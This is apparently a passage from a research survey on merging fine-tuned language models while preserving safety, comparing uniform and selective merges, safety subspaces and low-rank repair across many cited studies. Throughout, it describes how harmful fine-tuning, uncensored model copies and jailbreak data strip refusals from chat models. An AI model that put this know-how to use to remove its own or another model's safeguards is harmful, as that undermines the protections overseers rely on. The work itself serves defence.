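Standard merging methods treat every part of a weight update alike, whether or not safety or the domain skill depends on it. Some researchers blame this for much of the damage and think a merge that changes only the harmful part of an update could keep both safety and skill. The evidence comes from uniform merges, which apply one coefficient to a whole update, and selective merges, which treat some layers or individual weights differently from others.

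### Uniform merges

The simplest repair uses no safety data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a safety-trained chat model and mixed the result with the model they had started from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) · θ_safe + λ · θ_fine-tuned

The merged weights equal θ_safe + λτ, where τ is the fine-tuning update, so the method only scales the update down. Farn and colleagues tried it on three chat models and four tasks (reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools). They tested λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety.

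On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the merged model beat the fine-tuned one on both task score and safety in all four tasks. For example, after fine-tuning on patient-doctor conversations, the model answered 38.9% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test, up from 1.2%. The merged model answered 4.1%, and its medical replies were slightly closer to the reference answers. Across the three models, the merged model did better on both task score and HEx-PHI in eight of twelve cases. In the other four, at least one score was slightly worse.

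Much of this gain does not require selection. As explained above, the safety loss grows roughly with the square of the coefficient. If the domain loss also grows with the square of the distance from the fine-tuned model, the halfway model has a quarter of the maximum loss on each. This does not explain why the merged model was sometimes more skilled than the fine-tuned one. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had also damaged general abilities. Farn and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Llama-3 worse at following instructions, and that merging reversed most of the decline.

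RESTA leaves the domain update at full strength and adds the usual safety vector, a safe model minus an unsafe copy. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) made the unsafe copy by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 harmful questions, and added the vector, scaled by a coefficient λ, to fine-tuned models. Their derivation assumes that the fine-tuning update is a useful change minus some multiple of the safety vector. If λ equals that multiple, adding the scaled vector cancels that damage exactly, as doubling the safety coefficient did in Case 2. Any damage in other directions would remain.

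Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics, and used λ = 0.5 throughout. With LoRA, fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers on their test from 2.2% to 33.6%, and the repair lowered it to 13.2%. With full fine-tuning, the repair lowered the share from 22.2% to 4.7%. Task scores hardly changed. The largest drop with LoRA was in coding, from 15.9% to 14.6%, or two of the test's 164 problems.

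They varied λ for only one task, Chinese instructions. As λ increased, safety rose to about the original level, while the task score stayed close to the fine-tuned model's until λ reached 1. At least for that task, raising λ above 0.5 would have improved safety with almost no loss of skill. However, RESTA barely helped in Li and colleagues' experiments described earlier, where the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples.

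In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) merged models that had been trained separately from the same base model, Llama-3-8B. Their method, MergeAlign, is task arithmetic with both coefficients set to 1. The aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the domain models were experts in medicine and finance. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks per domain and the share of safe replies to the BeaverTails prompts. Thakkar and colleagues also used LoRA to train the experts with ORPO, a form of preference training.

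| Model | Medicine | Safe replies | Finance | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.4% | 67.8% | 74.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1% | 99.3% | 70.8% | 99.3% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 99.7% | 74.1% | 99.7% |
| SLERP | 62.2% | 95.5% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8% | 81.5% | 74.1% | 83.7% |

MergeAlign is as uniform as a merge can be, yet it kept nearly all of the safety and the average skill. The averages hide some losses. In finance, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on one benchmark and rose from 65.6% to 74.3% on another. Thakkar and colleagues also tried coefficients below 1, which did worse, but they didn't try any above 1. This fits Case 1, where averaging created a false trade-off by shrinking two compatible updates.

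The same sum failed when Thakkar and colleagues combined a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with the Qwen2.5 chat model, lowering both safety and mathematical skill. Because both fell, rather than one improving at the other's expense, the result suggests that the updates interfered with each other. Randomly dropping half of the updates' entries with DARE improved both scores, but not enough to restore mathematical skill.

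Uniform merging therefore does not always cause a conflict. The evidence for selection has to come from merges where even a well-chosen uniform coefficient leaves a conflict.

### What selection can gain

Selection helps if the skill and the damage lie in different parts of an update. Suppose a domain update changes two layers, with merge coefficients a and b, and the losses are

safety loss = 0.9a² + 0.1b²

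domain loss = 0.1(1 − a)² + 0.9(1 − b)².

The change to the layer with coefficient a causes most of the damage, and the change to the layer with coefficient b provides most of the skill. A uniform coefficient of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 on each objective. Dropping the first layer's change and keeping the second's in full gives a loss of 0.1 on each, so the selective merge is better on both.

The two objectives still conflict, because in both layers a coefficient of 0 is best for safety and a coefficient of 1 is best for the domain. Even the best merge with equal losses, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, has a loss of 0.09 on each objective. Selecting layers can also make both losses worse. If each layer carried half of the damage and half of the skill, dropping one layer would give a loss of 0.5 on each objective, twice that of the uniform merge.

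The idea of giving layers different coefficients goes back at least to 2023, when Lin, Lin and colleagues studied the "alignment tax", the loss of general abilities such as reading comprehension when developers train a model on human preferences. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, they averaged the weights from before and after this training, and found that varying the mix across parts of the network improved the trade-off between alignment and general abilities. They measured alignment mainly by a reward model's score, so they did not directly test refusals.

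Thakkar and colleagues tried a version of this idea with SLERP. They gave the domain expert a share of 0 in the outermost layers, rising to 1 in the middle. In medicine, this merge reached 62.2% accuracy and gave 92.3% safe replies on a second safety test. It beat both merges with a constant share on both measures. An expert share of 0.7 gave 62.1% and 79.4%, and a share of 0.3 gave 61.7% and 88.5%. But two constant shares give limited evidence about how others would perform, and MergeAlign's plain sum reached 98.3% on the same safety test with only 0.9 points less medical accuracy.

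Later methods choose the layers by comparing each layer's update with a safety-related direction, or go further and choose individual weights.

### Selecting layers

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the weights of a base model and its chat version. For each layer that LoRA changes, they compute the alignment matrix V, which is the chat weights minus the base weights. They then take the layer's fine-tuning update U and calculate

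C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and U′ = CU,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine similarity between U and U′ is below a threshold, U′ replaces U. Otherwise the layer keeps its update. Hsu and colleagues reason that an update far from the alignment direction is likely to be the one that weakens safety. (Methods that project updates away from a safety subspace rest on almost the opposite assumption.)

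C is a fast approximation to a projection, and it changes the update's size as well as its direction. It multiplies the part of U along each direction by a different factor. For an n × n matrix V, the average of these factors is ‖V‖/n. If chat training moved no weight by more than 0.002, the typical limit that Yu and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning, this average is at most 0.002. Applying C then nearly deletes the layer's update, unless U lies mainly in a few directions where V is unusually large.

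One of Hsu and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. When they then projected every layer, the rate returned to 3.0%, and the model scored 6.34 out of 10 for general conversation, compared with 6.31 for the original model. Discarding the update would also have restored the original scores.

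Fine-tuning on a mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test, because the model learns a useful skill that projection could damage. This fine-tuning raised Llama-2's summary score from 34% to 50.7% and its attack success rate to 45.5%. Projecting only seven layers cut the attack success rate to 8.8% and left the summary score at 49.8%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the layers, which cut the attack success rate from 20.6% to 10.3% and changed the summary score by no more than half a point.

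The damage from that mixture does seem to be spread unevenly across Llama-2's layers. But the mixture combined harmful examples with dialogue summaries, and the effects of two different kinds of training data may be easier to separate than a skill and its own side effects. When Hsu and colleagues trained only on harmless summaries, Safe LoRA improved both scores on Llama-2. On Llama-3, it lowered summary quality by 1.4 points and the attack success rate by only 0.3 points.

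Hsu and colleagues varied the similarity threshold and found that projecting more layers generally reduced the summary score. They mainly compared their method with two others that add safety examples to the training data, each at one setting. They did not include a uniform merge, so the results don't show whether scaling down the whole update would have done as well.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but do something gentler with the layers that fail it. They train a second LoRA update on examples of safe replies to harmful requests. In each layer below the threshold, they replace the domain update U with

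a · U + (1 − a) · S,

where S is the safety update for that layer and a is the domain update's share. The other layers keep U unchanged.

The threshold determines how many layers receive the safety update, and a determines how much of it each receives. Merging a small share of the update into many layers can therefore have a similar effect to merging a large share into a few, so the best value of each setting depends on the other. For Llama-2, Djuhera and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 and a = 0.8, which merged 28 of the 64 layers. Each merged layer received 1 − a, or 0.2, of the safety update, for a total of 5.6 layers' worth. Raising the threshold to 1 would merge all 64 layers and increase the total to 12.8. Keeping the total at 5.6 would then require raising a to about 0.91.

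SafeMERGE becomes a uniform merge when its threshold is set to 1. A full search over both of its settings therefore includes every uniform merge, so it can't do worse than a search over uniform merges alone, at least on the data used for tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on school mathematics (GSM8K) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test, both in percent. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and RESTA-Instruct merges the fine-tuned model with the original chat model.

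| Model | Llama-2, PubMedQA | Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 / 5.0 | 73.8 / 11.3 | 54.6 / 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.6 / 12.5 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.0 / 22.1 |
| SafeInstruct | 71.2 / 12.2 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 77.8 / 12.5 |
| RESTA | 57.1 / 5.8 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 56.3 / 18.3 |
| RESTA-Instruct | 64.5 / 8.1 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 65.7 / 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4 / 10.7 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.1 / 19.4 |
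| SafeMERGE | 72.2 / 8.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE outperforms every other merge in the table except RESTA on Llama-2, which was safer but lost almost all of the biomedical skill. The choice of layers mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the distance between U and its projection instead of their similarity, Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1% and harmful replies rose to 17.4%. That accuracy is far below the original model's, so merging badly chosen layers can be much worse than no repair.

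### Selecting individual weights

Some methods make the choice weight by weight. Djuhera and colleagues mention SOMF, which uses masks to restore safety, and Antidote, which zeroes the weights it identifies as harmful. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, also try to prevent collisions between tasks. They call the selected units neurons, but their formulas select individual weights.

Their method has three steps. It first scores each weight's importance for a task as the average size of

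weight × gradient of the task's loss,

once in the base model and once in the fine-tuned model. It keeps the weights that rank near the top in both. It then drops every weight that is important to more than one task, and merges what remains:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ · (mᵢ ⊙ τᵢ)

The mask mᵢ is 1 for the weights kept for task i and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. No two updates change the same weight.

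Ma and colleagues merged chat, mathematics and code models from three families. Their Mistral-7B results show the effect of the separation step. The attack success rate is measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Mistral-7B model | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics parent | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
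| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED without separation | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| LED | 16.0% | 50.3% |

Separation cut the attack success rate by 47 points, but it also lowered the mathematics score by 23 points. The final model is no better at mathematics than the chat parent, so the merge kept essentially none of the specialist's advantage. Separation therefore moved the model to a very safe position on the trade-off between safety and skill, but did not reconcile the two.

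The low attack success rate is hard to explain because both parents were much less safe, so the merged model can't simply have inherited its safety from the chat parent. Ma and colleagues warn that broken merges can look safe because they fail to answer anything. They excluded merges they judged to be broken, but did not test whether the remaining ones refused harmless requests.

The Llama-3 results better support the view that merging causes damage. The chat parent scored 81.1% on GSM8K and the mathematics parent 79.0%, yet every usable merge of the two scored below 60%. The chat parent also had an attack success rate of 21.5%, so that level of safety does not require weaker mathematics. LED did not repair the loss, scoring 49.9% with an attack success rate of 21.0%. The abstract of *LED-Merging* says the method preserves 95% of utility, but its score of 52.4% when merging all three Llama-3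 models is only 66% of the mathematics parent's score.

Merging the Llama-3 chat and code models went much better. LED had an attack success rate of 14.8% and solved 47.2% of the problems in a Python test, more than either parent model. But Model Stock, a method that averages the weights layer by layer without looking for safety-related ones, came close with 17.3% and 47.0%.

Ma and colleagues also found a large overlap between the 20% of weights most important for safety and the 20% most important for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers, which they interpret as a high risk of conflict. However, their importance score doesn't measure the direction in which each task would change a weight. Two tasks can depend on the same weight and need it to have the same value, in which case dropping it harms both. This may partly explain why separation reduced mathematics performance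 so much.

### How well the studies tuned the uniform merges

To show that a selective merge gives a better trade-off between safety and utility than any uniform merge, a study has to plot the full trade-off curve for uniform merges of the same weight updates. Most of these studies compared only a few points.

| Study | Settings varied for its own method | Settings varied for the methods it compared |
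|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues | λ from 0.1 to 0.9 | dropout and weight decay, 0.1 to 0.5 each |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | λ on one task, otherwise 0.5 | DARE alone, at one setting |
| Thakkar and colleagues | coefficients up to 1 | three sets of SLERP shares |
| Hsu and colleagues | similarity threshold | one setting each |
| Djuhera and colleagues | threshold and share a | RESTA from 0.1 to 0.5, Safe LoRA's threshold from 0.1 to 1 |
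| Ma and colleagues | mask sizes and coefficients | coefficients between 0.5 and 1 |

Djuhera and colleagues tuned the competing methods more carefully than most, but their comparison with RESTA is still uncertain. They chose a coefficient of 0.5 for RESTA, the highest they tried, and their results table shows only that setting. At this coefficient, RESTA removed 15.5 of the 17.4 points that Llama-2 had gained on PubMedQA. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same coefficient on the same chat model with little loss of skill, but they tested it on other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues also could not obtain the original harmful data, so they built their safety vector from other data sets, which may explain some of the loss.

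RESTA-Instruct is also a doubtful stand-in for Farn and colleagues' interpolation. Its formula in *SafeMERGE* multiplies the chat model's weights by 0.5 and adds them to the full fine-tuned weights. Taken literally, this makes the weights about 1.5 times their normal size, whereas the two coefficients in Farn and colleagues' method sum to one.

SafeMERGE also differed in what it merged, because its safety update came from extra training that made the chat models safer. For Llama-3.1, training on 1,000 examples lowered the share of harmful replies from 11.3% to 6.3%. Interpolating with the original chat model doesn't include that improvement, so part of SafeMERGE's lead may come from the new safety update rather than from selecting layers. SafeInstruct used safety examples from the same source, and on Qwen-2.5 its results were closer to SafeMERGE's than those of the uniform merges were.

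The fairest uniform baseline is SafeMERGE itself with a threshold of 1 and the best value of *a*. Djuhera and colleagues did not quite run this test. They varied the threshold while holding *a* fixed, and varied *a* while holding the threshold at a selective value, so their reported sweeps include uniform merging at only one dose for each model. That dose is much larger than the one in the selective merge. They also tuned on the test prompts, although a check with held-out data for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K gave similar scores.

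Ma and colleagues' study lacks a comparison with a wider range of coefficients. They searched separate mask sizes for safety, mathematics and code, but list a single scaling range of 0.5 to 1 for task arithmetic and TIES. If all updates shared one coefficient, these two methods could not give safety more weight.

Comparing selective and uniform merges, even with perfect tuning, would not settle whether a conflict remains, because selection can help even when one does. In the two-layer example, it cut both losses from 0.25 to 0.1 although safety and the domain disagreed in every layer. Comparing a merge with its parents is more informative. On Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, SafeMERGE matched or beat the fine-tuned model's accuracy on both tasks and was safer than the original chat model on both safety tests. Some accuracy gains were tiny, such as three or four of GSM8K's 1,319 problems for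 Llama-3.1, but on these models, keeping the original level of safety did not require giving up the new skill.

Safety and task accuracy could still conflict at a stricter level of safety. The Qwen-2.5 model that Djuhera and colleagues trained on 500 safety examples gave harmful replies to 5.8% of DirectHarm prompts, compared with 10.1% for the merged mathematics model. As the threshold rose, the merged models moved closer to their safety-trained parents and became less accurate on their tasks.

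## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Selective merging assumes that a developer can tell which part of an update affects safety. If safe behaviour depends on directions in weight space that are not involved in domain skills, a merge can add a skill without changing the weights along those directions. But if safety and general learning share directions, removing the harmful part of an update also removes some of the skill. Methods such as Safe LoRA estimate the safety directions from the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model.

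### Subspaces from alignment training

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether that difference, the alignment update, contains anything specific to safety. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. Because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, they made a second, safety-specific update by fine-tuning base models only on the safe replies in the BeaverTails data.

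An update contains one matrix of changes for each weight matrix in the model. A singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of pieces, ordered by size. Each piece reads one direction of the layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. Ponkshe and colleagues took the output directions of the k largest pieces as a candidate safety subspace. If these directions form the columns of a matrix U, any later fine-tuning update Δ splits into

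parallel part = UUᵀΔ and orthogonal part = Δ − UUᵀΔ.

Adding only the parallel part of the update to the chat model keeps the changes inside the subspace, while adding only the orthogonal part discards them. The energy ratio, ‖UUᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², is the share of the update's squared norm that lies in the subspace. If the subspace is spanned by k random directions in a d-dimensional space, the expected ratio is k/d.

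The team fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, then projected each update onto the candidate subspace and, for comparison, onto randomly chosen directions. For both updates, the energy ratio rose in proportion to k and was about the same in the candidate and random subspaces. The largest alignment directions therefore held no more of the harmful update than would be expected by chance.

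However, they had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Each cell gives the accuracy on GSM8K after the mathematics update, then the average harmfulness grade after the harmful update. GPT-4o-mini graded replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Chat model | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update |
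|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 50% / 1.65 | 53% / 1.80 | 61% / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 63% / 1.50 | 64% / 1.71 | 72% / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.40 | 74% / 1.56 | 81% / 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 2.80 | 17% / 3.05 | 21% / 3.29 | 36% / 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 1.74 | 23% / 1.91 | 24% / 2.34 | 30% / 3.41 |

The top directions produced more harm than random ones in all five models and more skill in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions along which any training changes behaviour most. But the results for skill and harm are less alike than they suggest. On Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For accuracy, the shares were 40% and 30%. Differences of one or two points on GSM8K are within sampling error, so it is unclear whether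 the top directions matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics.

In practice, a developer is more likely to have a single update that combines useful skills with harmful behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful, and then removed the top alignment directions from it. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

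The published tables for this experiment seem to show the effect of keeping directions rather than removing them. The captions are labelled "parallel", and the scores rise as the share of directions grows. On Qwen-2.5 3B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping the top three quarters of the directions gave 68% accuracy and 1.76 harmfulness, while keeping a random three quarters gave 65% and 1.75. On the 7B model, top and random directions both gave 75% accuracy, but harmfulness was 1.68 with the top directions and 1.56 with random ones.

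The random directions are a useful baseline for merging because keeping a random share ρ of the directions multiplies the update's component along any fixed direction by ρ on average, which is roughly what a merge coefficient of ρ does. So in these figures, choosing the alignment directions had no consistent advantage over scaling down the whole update.

The safety-specific update made the models only slightly safer, which weakened what should have been a sharper test. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness grade from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model. The resulting model solved only 2.4% of the mathematics problems before the full mathematics update and 15.1% after it. A subspace taken from such a weak update may miss the directions that matter most for safety.

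The main result also held for a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with DPO, another form of preference training, and for projections in single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On the two smaller Qwen models, the projections left scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost unchanged. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so over-refusal doesn't explain the results.

### What the overlap between updates shows

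A safety subspace could exist without coinciding with the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. For each update, they kept the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If these directions form the columns of Q₁ for one update and Q₂ for the other, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one spans a space that contains the other. Its expected value for random subspaces is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

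Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so Ponkshe and colleagues expected a safety subspace to appear as a large overlap between those two updates. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. Both came from fine-tuning the same chat model, which may explain part of the similarity. The shared starting model explains less well why the safety-specific update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

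Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, showed no clear division either. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

The overlap measure compares only output directions, so two updates can overlap heavily without conflicting. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. One update changes only the weight from input 1 to output 1, and another changes only the weight from input 2 to output 1. They change different weights, as in Case 1, but their overlap is 1 because both affect only output 1. A projection that selects output directions cannot keep one update and remove the other, although one that selects input directions would separate them perfectly.

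An experiment by Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggests that the choice of coordinates matters in real models. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B while freezing the weights that most affected its safety loss. The harmfulness score, averaged over four types of attack, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4 with half frozen. They then rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates, using the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts with safe refusals. In these coordinates, freezing only 10% of the values lowered the score to 14.7.

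Ponkshe and colleagues also argue that defences which project or filter updates are unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of utility. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report a counterexample. Their method, GuardSpace, uses subspaces computed from activations to restrict LoRA training. Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K with GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and its accuracy was two points higher, at 28.0%. Both experiments constrained training rather than merging finished updates. They show that safety and skill may be separable in another way even if they cannot be separated along one set of output directions.

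### A subspace from a model that no longer refuses

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), who are not the LED-Merging team, define the safety subspace more narrowly in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They take a chat model's weights and subtract those of a public copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. For each weight matrix, they use the k main output directions of this difference as the safety subspace.

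The work is part of SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark for models that gain skills through merging. In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues merged each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) with either a LoRA mathematics update or a public uncensored version of the model. They used four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, which gave 120 merged models. They tested each one on a fixed set of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and on the GSM8K mathematics test, and ran adaptive attacks on a smaller selection. They counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply unsafe. On a sample of 100 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, this rule matched their labels 84% of the time.

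They measured the share of each update's energy that lies in the safety subspace, which is the energy ratio described above. For the mathematics updates, it was 0.0011 or 0.0012 on all three models. Updates for code, medicine, finance and law, which they tested on Qwen, had the same tiny share. For the uncensored models, the share was 0.992 or 0.993.

A share of 0.001 is no higher than chance, so it is not evidence that skill updates specifically avoid the subspace. Ma and colleagues used k = 8 in their main experiments and k = 1 as a check. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random update would on average have 8/4,096, or about 0.002, of its energy in the eight-dimensional subspace. This is only a rough benchmark because layers differ in size, but almost any update would look nearly orthogonal to eight directions out of thousands. A developer can still delete this part of a skill update and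 leave about 99.9% of its energy untouched.

The figure of 0.99 follows partly from how the subspace is defined. Across five models, the top eight directions contained between 0.991 and 0.994 of the energy of the difference from which Ma and colleagues had derived them. The uncensored models removed refusals in the same way as the copies that define the subspace, so an overlap of 0.99 mainly shows that the two changes are alike.

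Their merging method, SubSafe-Merge, removes the part of each update that lies in the safety subspace:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ · (τᵢ − UUᵀτᵢ)

On Qwen, merging the uncensored model at a coefficient of 0.6 raised the attack success rate from 20% to 46%. With the projection, the rate was 18%, and GSM8K accuracy was 80% with or without the projection. On Llama, the projection lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 18%, and accuracy went from 69% to 71%. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 59% to 48%, which was also the original model's rate.

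Scaling the update down worked less well than projection. On Qwen, a plain merge with a coefficient of 0.2 still had an attack success rate of about 26%. But the projection had removed nearly all of the uncensored model's update, so the merged model was almost the original Qwen, which also scores 80% on GSM8K. The experiment shows that the subspace controls refusals and that math performance does not depend on the removed part. It does not test whether projection can keep a new skill while removing the harm that came with it, because the uncensored model had no new skill to preserve.

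Updates that were not used to define the subspace provide a better test. The next table gives attack success rates on Qwen; the original model's rate was 20%.

| Update merged into Qwen | Energy in the subspace | Plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored in the same way | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Uncensored in a related way | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Instruction tuning on Alpaca | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
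| Uncensored in a different way | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The update from Alpaca, a collection of general, harmless instructions, had about 17 times as much energy in the subspace as a random update would, but removing that part did not improve safety. The update in the last row was as close to orthogonal as a mathematics update, yet merging it more than doubled the attack success rate. Even a mathematics update could do damage from outside the subspace. On Mistral, merging one at 0.6 raised the attack success rate from 48% to about 65%, although only 0.0012 of its energy was in the subspace.

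The overlap is therefore a poor test of whether an update is safe to merge. Ma and colleagues also examined six public uncensored versions of Qwen. Five complied with 42% to 68% of the harmful requests, but only one had a high overlap. The researchers conclude that the measure reliably detects only changes made in the same way as the copy that defines the subspace.

### Low-rank repair

Researchers who repair fine-tuned models make stronger claims. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety occupies a low-rank subspace (one with relatively few directions). They also argue that this subspace is separate from general ability and that fine-tuning leaves it largely unchanged. They use the subspace to clean up a safety vector before adding it to a damaged model.

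They first obtain the vector δ by subtracting a copy trained on 500 harmful answers from the safe chat model. They then run the chat model on 128 harmful requests that it refuses, record each layer's outputs and find their main directions. The repaired model is

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α · P · δ,

where P projects the safety vector onto these directions, giving more weight to the larger ones, and α sets the strength. A threshold determines how many directions to keep in each matrix.

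Zhou and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. The table below shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the task score, then the share of AdvBench requests the model refused. The medical score is BLEU, which measures similarity to reference answers, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
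| Classifying news | 86 / 4% | 69 / 51% | 85 / 100% |
| Classifying questions | 63 / 4% | 25 / 33% | 64 / 100% |
| Medical dialogue | 44 / 11% | 18 / 91% | 42 / 99% |

LSSF restored refusals with almost no loss of skill, while RESTA, which adds the whole safety vector, seriously reduced skill. However, Zhou and colleagues ran RESTA only with a coefficient of 1, the value at which Bhardwaj and colleagues had seen the task score begin to fall, so a poor choice of coefficient may explain part of the gap. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain RESTA matched LSSF's accuracy in classifying news, and the model refused 99% of the AdvBench requests.

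A second experiment gives better evidence that the useful part of a safety vector can be separated from its side effects. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on jailbreak data, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3% to 20.0%, and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the projected update to the original model, it also refused 98% of the time, but scored 68.5% on BBH and 81.9% on instruction following. Many of the side effects therefore lay outside the directions that LSSF kept.

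These results don't establish that the subspace holds only safety. Zhou and colleagues inferred from the models' scores that it is separate from general ability, and they did not try random directions or directions from harmless prompts. Their mathematical argument assumes that the main directions exclude the part of a safety vector that harms general skills, which is close to what they want to prove. The subspace is also not always small. At a threshold of 0.9, one matrix kept a share of its directions more than 30 percentage points higher than another matrix in the same layer did, so it kept over 30% of them.

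*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that only about 20 directions in each weight matrix were enough to return models to their earlier level of safety after harmful fine-tuning. It is less certain that the safety subspace is stable. *SafeAnchor* (2026) re-estimates its safety subspace after each new domain because training may change which directions matter.

### How the findings fit together

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusals in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace is specific to safety. The other studies mostly support the weaker claim, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles and abstracts suggest.

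An example with two numbers shows how a few directions can control refusals even when some of the damage lies outside them. Let a model's tendency to refuse be r · h, where h is the strength of its internal signal that a request is harmful and r is how strongly that signal triggers a refusal. For harmful requests, both start at 1. A copy with r = 0 never refuses, so the difference between the two models gives a safety subspace with one direction, r.

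Suppose a domain update lowers h to 0.2 for harmful requests. The tendency to refuse falls to 0.2, although the update has no component along r. Projecting the update away from r therefore changes nothing, as Ma and colleagues saw with the Alpaca update. But adding enough of the safety vector to raise r to 5 restores the tendency to 1, so a low-rank repair can work even when the damage happened elsewhere.

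Such a repair could cause over-refusal. If a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous has h = 0.1, raising r to 5 increases the tendency to refuse it from 0.1 to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues tested refusals only on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether this happened.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence for such other routes. In Llama 2 chat models, about 3% of the weights mattered for safety but not for general ability. To find these weights, Wei and colleagues had to exclude those important for general ability, because the most safety-relevant parts of the model were important for both. Freezing the weights most important for safety did little to preserve safety during fine-tuning, so a few weights probably don't store all of it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions,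 the attack success rate was 94% whether they froze none of the weights or the 48% most important for safety, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safety mechanism.

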